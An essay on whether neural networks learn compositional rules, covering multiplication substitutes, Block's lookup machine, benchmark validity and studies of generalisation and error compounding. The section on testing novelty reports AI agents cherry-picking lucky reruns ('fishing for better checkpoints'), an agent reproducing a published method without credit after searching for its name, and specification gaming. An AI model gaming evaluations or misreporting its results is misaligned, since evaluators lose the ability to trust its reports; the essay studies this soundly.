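Long multiplication, the school method for multiplying whole numbers, multiplies each digit of one number by each digit of the other and adds up the results with the right number of zeros. A substitute method keeps the first four digits of each number, turns any later digits into zeros, and looks up the product of the four-digit parts in a table.

| Problem | Long multiplication | Substitute |
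| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 × 34 | 408 | 408 |
| 9,999 × 9,999 | 99,980,001 | 99,980,001 |
| 47,320 × 19,220 | 909,490,400 | 909,490,400 |
| 47,323 × 19,223 | 909,690,029 | 909,490,400 |

The two give the same answer for all 100 million pairs of numbers of up to four digits, so no test on those numbers could tell them apart. On random pairs of five-digit numbers, the substitute is right only when both end in zero, which happens 1% of the time. Its mistakes also look minor. The wrong answer in the last row has the right length and the right first three digits, and is off by only 0.02%, so a teacher might well blame carelessness.

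Suppose someone trains a network on numbers of up to four digits. Both procedures fit those data perfectly, so the data alone give no reason to prefer one to the other, as with the robot's 49 timings. Networks can pass without a rule. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) cites experiments in which networks learned the "right" answers to millions of randomly labelled examples, where there was no rule to find.

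Defenders can reply that training doesn't favour all solutions equally. The table takes up about 400 megabytes and long multiplication takes a few lines of code, so a network with limited capacity should learn something compact. This is a good argument against the table, and it gets stronger as the numbers grow, since a table for 20-digit numbers would need 10⁴⁰ entries. It is much weaker against a program that shortens the numbers and then does long multiplication on what is left, because that program is only about one line longer than long multiplication alone.

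Developers can also reward generalisation more directly. In meta-learning, which Griffiths and colleagues discuss at length, a network practises on many small problems, each with its own training examples and test, and is rewarded when it uses the examples to answer the test correctly. This has made even small networks much better at composing. But the practice tests are also finite, so the same argument applies to anything outside them.

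In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discusses MathGLM, a 2023 model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 million arithmetic records. It got 85% of five-digit multiplications right, against about 5% for ChatGPT at the time, but its accuracy fell steadily as the numbers grew. These results suggest, as Marcus concluded, that it generalised by similarity to its training examples and did not learn the multiplication algorithm.

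The decline alone doesn't show this, though, because failures, like successes, can fit more than one account of what a network has learned. A five-digit multiplication involves 25 single-digit products. A network that really did long multiplication but got 0.64% of those products wrong would also score 85%, and its score would drop to about 53% on ten-digit numbers, which involve 100 products.

### What a thousand successes establish

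Statistics can turn a perfect score into a limit on the failure rate. If a model fails a proportion $p$ of the time, it gets through 1,000 problems without a failure with probability $(1-p)^{1000}$. This probability is at least 5% only if

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

So 1,000 successes in a row put the failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. (For other numbers of problems, dividing 3 by the number gives nearly the same answer.)

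The limit applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. The overall failure rate is an average over kinds of problem, weighted by how common each kind is, so a model could fail every problem of a kind that makes up less than 0.3% of the distribution. Suppose one problem in 1,000 has two five-digit numbers and the rest are short. The substitute then has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 random problems. In an accounts department where half the problems have two five-digit numbers, it would get about half of all problems wrong.

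The calculation also assumes that the problems are independent. If a benchmark generates its 1,000 items from 20 templates by changing names and numbers, and a model solves either all the items from a template or none, then a perfect score is closer to 20 independent successes than to 1,000. The upper limit on the failure rate for new templates is then about 14%.

### Block's lookup-table machine

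The multiplication substitute fails on longer numbers, so a better test would expose it. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that behaves sensibly throughout a conversation, whatever anyone types. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one party's remarks are all sensible. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge replies, it searches for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. Block says that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers thought of every reply.

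If Block is right, even correct behaviour on every possible input doesn't guarantee any particular internal process. This matters most if "solved" requires having the rule. Block's machine would be perfectly reliable for an hour, but it has no rule of conversation, and it doesn't generalise because its list already covers everything. Hanoch Ben-Yami disputes the example in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, arguing that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal process, shows that it lacks intelligence.

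The example doesn't show that any real model works this way. Block considers the objection that an hour's conversation would require some 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. That is enough to attack a definition of intelligence, as he was doing, but not to explain how an actual model works. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calculated that physics would allow a memorising machine to keep up a conversation for no more than a few seconds (*In support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, 2015).

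Millière and Buckner treat pure lookup as a null hypothesis about language models. They argue that models do more than lookup because they can blend patterns from their training data into new outputs. The proofs of open problems are stronger evidence for the same conclusion.

Block also mentions a machine that needs less storage because it combines a fairly small number of stored conversations with a set of tricks. He had in mind Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words like "father" and returning a stock question. Calculations about storage don't rule out this hybrid, which is closer to what today's critics suspect, a mixture of stored fragments, near matches and shortcuts that works on the common cases.

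### Whether a benchmark measures the ability in its name

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is named for. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a capability as a construct, which researchers cannot measure directly, as they can height, and must infer from patterns among scores. Scores on different tests of mathematical reasoning should broadly agree with one another (convergent validity), and more than they agree with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a model's scores in mathematics and history always rose together, the mathematics tests might be measuring something more general. But agreement alone is not enough. The multiplication substitute would do well on all of ten benchmarks that used only short numbers, and their agreement would not show that it can multiply.

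Published benchmarks often fall short of these standards. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity. The 0.3% limit requires random sampling, which 17.1% of the benchmarks used at least in part. To compare results, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

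Bean and colleagues give an example similar to the multiplication case. AIME, an American mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Scores on a benchmark that reuses these questions will not predict how a model does with larger numbers.

These percentages are rough because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, and the review covers papers only up to 2024. Poor validity can also make models look worse than they are. About a fifth of the benchmarks require an output format that can be hard to produce, so a model can fail a reasoning question because of how it formatted the answer.

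### Marcus on reliability and symbolic tools

Marcus has called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the biggest advance since the language model. He disputes how reliable such systems are and which part of them explains their success.

Marcus writes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that "the key problem with GenAI has been reliability". He was responding to a graph from METR, an AI evaluation organisation, of the length of software task that models complete half the time. Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar, that the same graph at 80% is much less dramatic, and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. His objection has some force for compositional work such as long proofs, where errors multiply unless something catches them.

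Marcus explains recent gains in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*: "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." Neurosymbolic systems combine neural networks with conventional programs that follow explicit rules. His evidence is Claude Code's leaked source code, whose central component has 3,167 lines and 486 branch points, in the style of classical AI. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) cites a university study that classified 98.4% of the leaked code as infrastructure around a simple loop, in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

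Counting lines of code is a poor way to find out whether the model or the program around it does the composing. Infobae describes the model as supplying the expertise, while the program handles permissions, tools and memory without understanding the subject. Code that checks whether the model may delete a file doesn't help it write a correct function, but running the model's code and returning the error messages probably helps a lot. To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to run the same model without its tools, or a weaker model with them.

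Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, applied the same analysis to the Riemann hypothesis. He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but credited it largely to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean, and to mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics. He doubts that the method will work in fields such as medicine or business, where nobody can formally verify an answer. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* also leaves open the possibility that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding.

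Marcus is right that this success may not transfer, but he gives the tools too much credit for the composition. Mathlib provides parts, and Lean rejects parts that don't fit together. Neither decides which parts to combine to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so that work belongs to Alpöge and Claude. Lean mainly improved reliability.

Some prominent researchers reject Marcus's recommendation. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, says in Scientific American that adding a more hand-crafted symbolic element is "probably a mistake".

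### The view that the whole system composes

One can accept Marcus's facts and conclude that compositional ability belongs to the model and its tools together. A model asked for 47,323 × 19,223 can write one line of Python that gives the exact answer, and the same line works for numbers with hundreds of digits. The system then has a true multiplication procedure even if the network does not. This satisfies the reliability reading of "solved", but it leaves the rule reading open if the question is about neural networks.

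Tools also leave some of the composition to the network. Suppose a hall has 12 rows of 40 seats and 37 seats are broken. To count the working seats, the model has to enter (12 × 40) − 37 into the calculator, which gives 443. If it enters 12 × (40 − 37) instead, the calculator will correctly return 36. An exact tool does not fix a wrong combination of parts, and outside programming and formal mathematics there is often no checker to detect the error.

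### Symbols as a description of the problem

Griffiths and colleagues take a position between the camps. The group includes Brenden Lake, whose SCAN experiments provided much of the early evidence against neural networks. They now argue that networks show compositionality and productivity comparable to people's when both are judged by the same standards. For example, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure that appears nowhere in its training data, and its new sentences generally follow the rules of syntax.

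Griffiths and colleagues keep a role for symbols, chiefly as a description of the problem. They rely on the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the computational level, which describes what problem a system solves, and the algorithmic level, which describes the steps and representations it uses. In their view, logic and grammar describe very well what people and networks are approximating, but a neural network may better describe how they do it. They add that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, such as language, computer code and mathematics.

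If networks behave systematically without built-in symbols, people's systematic behaviour no longer supports Fodor and Pylyshyn's inference that the mind uses symbols. Millière and Buckner likewise argue that even if a network composes, we can't tell from its behaviour whether it implements a classical symbol system or composes in some other way.

The distinction between levels does not settle whether networks generalise. Long multiplication and the four-digit substitute give different answers to some problems, so they already differ at the computational level. A network that has learned either one can be called an approximation of multiplication, and the disagreement is about how good the approximation is and where it fails. Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge that gaps remain. For example, a change in capitalisation, spelling or tone can lead a model to give an unsafe answer to a dangerous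 request.

They call for more diagnostic tasks and for study of the networks themselves. One of the five has since pursued this. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) report in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* that symbolic structures closely approximate the internal representations of several language models.

### Whether the same doubt applies to people

If a finite test can't establish an ability, it is hard to see how anyone could know that a person can multiply. A teacher sees each pupil solve a limited number of problems, and those solutions are compatible with the four-digit substitute or with countless others. A standard of proof that nobody could meet would be useless for comparing people with machines. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that if a robot behaved like a speaker, we could attribute knowledge of the language to it "with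 as much right as to a human speaker", even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

This reply defeats the claim that tests can never show what a learner has learned. It doesn't show that a given test is enough. The difference is easiest to see in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{substitute} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{substitute})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{rule})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{substitute})}$$

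Both procedures are certain to pass a four-digit test, so the last fraction is 1 and a perfect score doesn't change the odds. The same is true for a pupil, but the teacher starts with better odds because a pupil has met perhaps a few thousand multiplications and can't have memorised 100 million products. Earlier pupils who passed similar tests also went on to multiply longer numbers. A language model may have met far more examples, and people have much less experience of how well a model that passes will perform elsewhere.

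A better test can change the odds quickly. One correct answer to a random five-digit problem multiplies the odds favouring the rule over this substitute by about 100, and three correct answers multiply them by a million. Other substitutes would remain, such as one that works up to eight digits, but testers can look for those too, so it is possible to find out what abilities people and machines have.

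Asking how a network got its answers isn't a double standard, because people can also lose credit when we learn how they got theirs. Block describes Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. Once you know this, you no longer think Jones is good at chess, even though his moves are as good as before.

Critics sometimes hold networks to a standard that people would fail. Griffiths and colleagues note that people also use heuristics in compositional tasks, and that both people and language models are worse at judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with world knowledge. If an occasional lapse proved that a learner lacked the rule, most people would lack it. Griffiths and colleagues therefore want "species-fair" tests that put people and machines on roughly equal terms.

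Networks are easier to study than people in one respect. Millière argues that it may be premature to dismiss language models by appealing to the distinction between competence and performance, because researchers can control what a model learns from and intervene on its internal states. A teacher can't control a pupil's past learning in this way, for example by removing all exposure to five-digit numbers. But outsiders usually can't run such experiments on the most capable models either, because they have neither the training data nor access to the network.

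### Points of fact in dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what "solved" should mean, and experiments won't settle that. But the camps also differ on several points of fact:

- How closely the training data matched the test problems, and how much data the models needed.
- Whether accuracy on longer problems falls only as fast as occasional slips would predict. If Marcus is right that networks generalise by similarity, it should also fall on unfamiliar problems that take no more steps.
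- How often agents succeed at tasks where 50% is not good enough, and how well the tasks in evaluations represent ordinary work.
- How much of a system's success remains when researchers remove the tools, the checker or the human guide, and how much of it a weaker model could achieve with the same help.
- Whether networks contain reusable parts and operations that combine them, and whether changing one of those parts changes the answer in the way the rule predicts.

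## How new the tested combinations were and how much data they took

Test problems vary in how new they are to a network. If 347 × 52 wasn't in its training data, 347 × 50 and 347 × 2 may have been, and then the network only has to add two familiar answers. Or the closest training examples may have been the times table. A correct answer is much better evidence of compositional learning in the second case, so the dispute about memorisation depends on how close the training data came to the test. The amount of data also matters, because the generalisation reading of "solved" requires learning from limited data. A learner that needs a million examples of a short procedure doesn't meet that requirement, even if all its answers end up right.

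### Matching fragments of earlier solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured nearness by representing the work a problem requires as a computation graph. The school method for 7 × 49 is to multiply 7 × 9 to get 63, write down the 3 and carry the 6. The next steps are to multiply 7 × 4 to get 28, add the 6 to get 34, and write the 3 after it to get 343. Each number is a node, with arrows from the numbers used to compute it. The longest chain runs through 63, the carried 6, 34 and 343, so the graph is four steps deep. A wide graph has many intermediate results to track in parallel.

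They drew such graphs for three tasks: multiplying numbers of up to five digits, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list so that no two are neighbours and the sum is as large as possible. (For the list 3, 5, 3, the answer is the two 3s.) GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew.

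Nobody outside OpenAI knows which multiplications were in GPT-4's training data, so its 59% accuracy doesn't show how it got its answers. The experiments on GPT-3 are more informative, because Dziri and colleagues could train that model further on data they chose. They trained it on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with answers. It then solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training on solutions with every intermediate step written out gave the same pattern. Dziri and colleagues also tried two very long training runs, at a combined cost of $90,000, because networks sometimes start to generalise long after they have mastered their training data, which researchers call grokking. Neither run helped with larger problems.

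Dziri and colleagues then checked whether each step in the model's working, together with everything that led up to it, appeared in the training data. Such matches were significantly more frequent in problems the model got right than in those it got wrong. They concluded that Transformers solve these problems largely by matching fragments of solutions in their training data, without learning the procedure.

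This correlation could also arise because some calculations are both common and easy. A problem full of zeros and ones shares many fragments with other problems, and a learner that follows the procedure would also make fewer mistakes on it. You could separate the two explanations by comparing problems that are equally hard but have different numbers of matches in the training data.

Dziri and colleagues also tested the model on four-digit numbers times two-digit numbers, a size left out of training. Of the correct answers, 82.3% came with at least one mistake in the written working, so those answers can't have come from the working alone. The researchers suspect that many of these products were in the model's original training data. They also found shortcuts that don't depend on having seen the answer before. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers,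 so a network can get it right without doing the rest of the multiplication, and GPT-3 learned patterns of this kind.

The 59% is out of date as a measure of what language models can do, since a current model can do the multiplication in Python and solve the list task with a few lines of code. Dziri and colleagues recommended combining Transformers with planning modules and with methods for refining a first answer. But they also suggested that writing an answer one word at a time is a basic obstacle that step-by-step working can't remove. That suggestion has held up poorly, given what models trained to reason in writing have since proved. The finding about GPT-3 still shows that a network can be almost perfect on new problems of familiar sizes without having learned the procedure.

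### Coverage at scale

GPT-3's training had covered multiplications of only a few sizes. But networks may learn to compose if they are trained on enough different combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) tested this in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, using plain networks with no design features meant to help. They chose artificial tasks because only artificial tasks let them control exactly which combinations the training data contained.

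Each of their task families has $M$ modules, and each task combines up to $K$ of them, so the number of tasks grows roughly as $M^K$. In the main family, each module is a table of connection strengths. A weighted sum of the chosen tables gives the settings of a small network, and the learner has to predict that network's output for a given input. The learner gets the input and a description of the task but never sees the tables. With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three. In the other family, an agent moves around a grid, and the modules are different things that earn it a reward.

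Redhardt and colleagues scaled up the data by adding modules, combining more of them in each task and holding back fewer tasks. They scaled up the networks by adding units and layers. They scored predictions on held-back tasks by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for ones no better than always guessing the average. Scores rose with the number of training tasks. The number of training tasks a network needed to score above 0.95 grew more slowly than the total number of tasks, so training could cover a smaller share of the combinations as the total grew. Given enough data, larger networks also did better, even though they have more room to memorise their training tasks.

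They offer a partial explanation. If a network has found the structure, the number of units it needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas a network that memorises needs capacity for every task. Going from 16 modules to 32 at most doubles the units needed for the compositional solution, but it multiplies the number of six-module combinations by 113. The compositional solution therefore becomes far more compact than memorisation as families grow. Redhardt and colleagues prove that such a solution exists, but it is an open question whether training is guaranteed to find it, though training often does seem to favour simple solutions.

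The form of the task description mattered little. With 16 modules and three per task, networks scored 1.00 when the description was an instruction in words and 0.97 when it gave only example inputs and outputs, from which they had to infer the modules.

What did matter was which combinations the training data contained:

| Training tasks | Result on held-back tasks |
| --- | --- |
| A random or balanced selection | Good generalisation |
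| Selection in which some module never appears | Generalisation suffers |
| Modules split into groups that never appear together | Generalisation suffers |
| A few modules much more common than the rest | No harm |
| A few modules much rarer than the rest | A noticeable drop |

### Whether the coverage condition concedes the sceptic's point

Redhardt and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the training distribution has to cover the task space sufficiently for networks to generalise compositionally. A sceptic could reply that this was always the objection, since networks do well where their training data surround the test items, and that calling this "compositional generalisation" only gives it a new name.

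Part of the condition is logically necessary, though. If a module never appears in training, the learner can't find out what it does. If the modules fall into groups that never appear together in training, Redhardt and colleagues prove that different families can agree on every training task and disagree on the held-back ones. The robot whose verbs and modifiers came in two separate groups had the same problem, and one additional command solved it. People need this kind of coverage as much as networks do, so the requirement doesn't count against networks.

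The drop for rare modules is different, because even a rare module can appear in enough tasks to determine what it does. If a network still fails, the limitation is in the learner. Redhardt and colleagues suggest that a module seen only a handful of times is easy to memorise, which leaves little pressure to learn how it combines with others. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) reports a similar result for SCAN. Transformers did poorly when most of the action words appeared in only one or very few composed commands, and adding more words with just a definition or a single example each didn't help. In the extreme case, the original "jump" split, networks scored around 1%, whereas someone who has just learned the verb "to blog" can immediately say that she blogged twice.

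I think the evidence supports only part of the sceptic's objection. Networks can handle combinations that weren't in their training data, which contradicts the strong version of the objection. But they need training examples of each part in more combinations than a good learner would need.

Variety also mattered more than volume in other studies. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the amount of data and the range of combinations separately when training vision models. Generalisation depended on the range, and adding more pictures of the same combinations did not make up for a narrow one. An older study of database questions, *-CFQ* (2020), found that generalising to new combinations remained hard at every training set size, although more data kept reducing the errors.

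The evidence on model size is mixed. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes work by Qiu and colleagues in which larger language models, after further training on a task, generally did no better than smaller ones on new combinations, and sometimes did worse. Larger models improved when they learned from examples in the prompt, but smaller models with further training still beat them. *COGITAO* (2025) reports a direct test of whether scale helps on visual puzzles, in which networks with 25 million parameters did not noticeably outperform networks with 1 million. This doesn't necessarily contradict Redhardt and colleagues, who found that size helps when there is enough data. The *COGITAO* networks all trained on 100,000 examples, which may have been too few for the larger ones to benefit.

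These findings are hard to apply to frontier models because, as Redhardt and colleagues note, nobody knows which training distributions would be sufficient for real-world data. If the results on small networks carry over, frontier models should be good at new combinations of common parts and noticeably worse with rare parts. The disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture fits the first prediction, since its tools were standard in one field and almost unused in the other. The second could be tested fairly easily by teaching a model a new operation from one or two examples and then asking it to use that operation in many combinations.

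### The cost of learning a single composition

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, directly measured how many examples a network needs to learn a task once it has enough examples to learn all the task's parts. A learner that reuses the parts should need few examples, and certainly fewer than it needed to learn the parts.

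One of their tasks is to follow a chain of words through a list. The last two characters of each word are the first two of the next, so "ab4fq" leads to the word that starts with "fq". The solver must output the right-hand neighbour of each word it lands on. The parts are finding the matching word, moving one word left and moving one word right. Separate exercises, such as copying a list forwards or backwards, teach each part.

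Thomm and colleagues trained a 150-million-parameter network from scratch on the exercises and the full task together. It mastered the exercises, but it needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as the exercises required in total. Leaving out the exercises made no significant difference, which suggests that the network learned the full task from the beginning rather than building it from parts. The other three tasks, one of which was multiplication, showed the same pattern.

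To show how little data the task needs, they also wrote a simple search program that could use the parts as ready-made operations. It learned the full task from one example. The comparison somewhat favours the program because it was given the parts, and recognising that a copying exercise contains a reusable operation may well be what makes the task hard. They also point out that the million examples contain about six times as many tokens as there are words that a typical 13-year-old has heard. But their tokens were single characters, so the two amounts are not far apart when counted in words.

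Thomm and colleagues trained a smaller network, with 28 million parameters, to produce the intermediate results partway through its layers. It learned the task from 300,000 examples, while the larger network, trained without this guidance, scored 0% with that many. So the architecture can represent the solution, and a network without guidance needs much of its data to discover the intermediate steps. But 300,000 examples is still more than learning the parts required.

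These results seem hard to reconcile with those of Redhardt and colleagues, whose networks generalised to most of a family after training on part of it. A plausible reason is that Redhardt and colleagues trained on many combinations of the same modules, so a network that learned the modules did better on all of them. Thomm and colleagues trained on the parts and on one way of combining them. That training doesn't reward reusing parts in general, and a network can do perfectly well by learning each exercise as a separate task.

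### Practice at composing

If that diagnosis is right, training on many different compositions should make the next one easier to learn. Lake and Baroni tested this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), six years after their SCAN paper. They taught 25 people a small invented language whose words stood for coloured circles, such as a red circle, or for operations on them, such as "three times". After studying 14 examples, people answered about 81% of new instructions correctly under the language's rules.

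Lake and Baroni then trained a small Transformer on about 100,000 practice episodes. Every episode had its own invented grammar, so memorising a word's meaning in one episode did not help in the next, and the network had to learn how to infer the rules from the examples. It got about 82% right on the same test as the people. A perfect score was not the goal, because Lake and Baroni had put human-like errors into some of the practice answers so that the network would also match people's mistakes. The method also brought errors on SCAN's "jump" split below 1%.

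The network and the people needed the same 14 examples for the new language, which is a big change from 2017. But the network had also needed practice episodes, whose grammars resembled those in the test. With meta-learning, then, training has to cover the kinds of grammar in the test rather than the combinations of words. The network failed completely on SCAN's length split, where the answers were longer than any in practice.

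*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf et al., ICLR 2026) extends the method from words to pictures. The solver sees examples of simple changes to shapes on a grid, such as moving or rotating them, and then has to apply a combination it hasn't seen. A network with 5.7 million parameters, trained with the same sort of practice, far outperformed GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini. It performed about as well as the winner of the 2024 ARC Prize, a language model with 8 billion parameters.

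The result shows that composing in this domain doesn't require a large network. It is weaker evidence that large language models can't compose, because the small network had practised this exact type of puzzle and the general models had not. Those models are also old, and current ones solve over 90% of the harder puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, although developers don't disclose how much practice on similar puzzles contributed to that.

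Reinforcement learning can give a full-sized language model practice at composing. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, invented functions that transform strings of letters and gave the functions meaningless names, so the model couldn't have seen them before. They first taught the model each function separately. Then they used reinforcement learning on problems that apply one function to the output of another, rewarding only correct final answers. The model learned to handle pairs of functions it had never seen together, and it also improved on chains of more than two functions, which it had not practised.

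Two comparisons in that study help explain why. The model did not gain the ability from reinforcement learning on single functions, so it needed problems that reward composition. When Yuan and colleagues used the same problems for ordinary next-token training, the model did not generalise in this way, so the problems alone were not enough. The skill also carried over to a different kind of task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Thomm and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse and didn't find it.

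Whether all this counts as learning from "limited data" depends on whether earlier training is included. A current model may need only two or three examples to pick up a new rule, as few as a person needs, but it has already trained on far more text than anyone could read. Neither way of counting is obviously wrong. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment also brought decades of experience with language to their 14 examples, and it would be inconsistent to count the network's earlier learning but not theirs. Even with that experience included, people have learned from far less data. On the evidence so far, networks can learn new combinations from a few examples after training on very large amounts of data, but no one has shown that they can do it after training on only about as much data as a person gets.

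### When a test of novelty stops being one

Invented functions are guaranteed to be new, but they are artificial. Real discoveries make more convincing tests, provided the model has not read about them. Epoch AI built such a test around Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for the models of mid-2026 to have seen it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of GPU time, with no internet access, and had to invent a method that improved on a strong starting point.

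Sol achieved 15% of the gain that SDPO provides, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Sol's figure would be 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Even that gain seems to have come from methods Sol already knew. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and reported the lucky results, and Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

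By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, which it didn't credit. It had also searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Owen and Bye attribute its score mostly to memory. The scores therefore don't show that Astra was better than Sol at inventing methods, because the task was probably a test of memory for Astra but not for Sol. Software benchmarks have a similar problem once their solutions are public.

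The later runs also make the earlier ones harder to interpret. Astra still fell short of the original paper. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments failed, and Fable 5 didn't match the paper even when Epoch AI gave it the text. If models can't get the full gain when they know the answer, some of Sol's shortfall must come from trouble carrying out experiments. So 15% probably understates how well Sol can come up with a new combination of ideas. And since this is a single invention, even a perfect score would have been weak evidence about the next one.

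Other tests of AI research give a similar picture, with somewhat better results when the goal is easy to measure. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents improve a training recipe without internet access. None of them produced a fundamentally new method, and everything that worked resembled something in the existing literature. For the question of compositional learning this is less damning than it sounds, because a useful new mixture of known ingredients is a composition. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 beat the best known recipe for quickly training a network to recognise small images, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. (As the title indicates, Fable 5 was also the best at exploiting the rules of the test.)

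*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes "shadow evaluations", in which agents work on the question of an unpublished paper, so they can't have read the answer. The agents were given two questions and managed the engineering for both, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents' main weaknesses were creativity and judgement, whereas a model that only struggled to combine known techniques would be expected to fail first at something else. A question stops being a fair test once its paper is published and the next generation of models trains on it, so the evaluators plan to repeat the exercise with new questions.

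## Whether skill holds as problems get longer and deeper

The easiest way to make a problem new is to make it longer, since no training data can cover more than a tiny share of the possible multiplications of 40-digit numbers. A learned rule should work at any length, so a model that fails on problems longer than its training examples may be using a substitute for the rule. But even a learner who has the rule makes more mistakes on longer problems, so a fall in accuracy is little evidence that the rule is missing unless it is steeper than occasional slips would explain.

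### What occasional slips predict

Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, whatever happened on the other steps, and one wrong step ruins the answer. It then gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. Setting this equal to 0.5 gives the length that it completes half the time:

$$n = \frac{\ln(0.5)}{\ln(p)}$$

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, that length rises to about 693 steps, though a test of single steps would show an improvement of only 0.9 percentage points. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that slow progress on short tasks can hide rapid growth in the length of task that models can complete.

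By the same formula, a model with 99.9% accuracy per step can succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of up to about 10 steps. Whatever the value of $p$, raising the required success rate from 50% to 99% makes the longest task a model can handle about 69 times shorter, which supports Marcus's complaint that 50% is a low bar.

Real models violate the formula's assumptions, so they can do better or worse than it predicts. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of those mistakes has an effective accuracy of 99.9% per step. It then has about a 50% chance of completing 693 steps correctly, instead of 69. Lean's error messages help with long proofs in this way. But a mistake can also make further mistakes more likely, which makes accuracy fall faster than $p^n$.

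Sinha and colleagues found this second effect in a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge, only following instructions. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on.

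The cause could have been the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and it makes sense given pretraining, since a page of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the earlier answers were all correct, but they still got worse as the errors increased. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

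Written reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in one answer. Without it, even the largest models tested managed no more than six at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made about one in every 10,000 additions. A model that fails after six additions can still add, so a steep fall in accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model lacks the rule.

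Newer models still do worse on longer problems, at least with harder material. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write programs that simulate events in a three-dimensional world. On one task, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-stage sequences was roughly a fifth of its score on short ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 did about as badly when it ran inside Claude Code. Astra declined much less when it ran inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding program. Each stage of a longer sequence may also be harder to simulate, so these scores can't be compared directly with $p^n$. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, concludes that no theory yet predicts how their performance declines.

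### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution while the rules stay the same.

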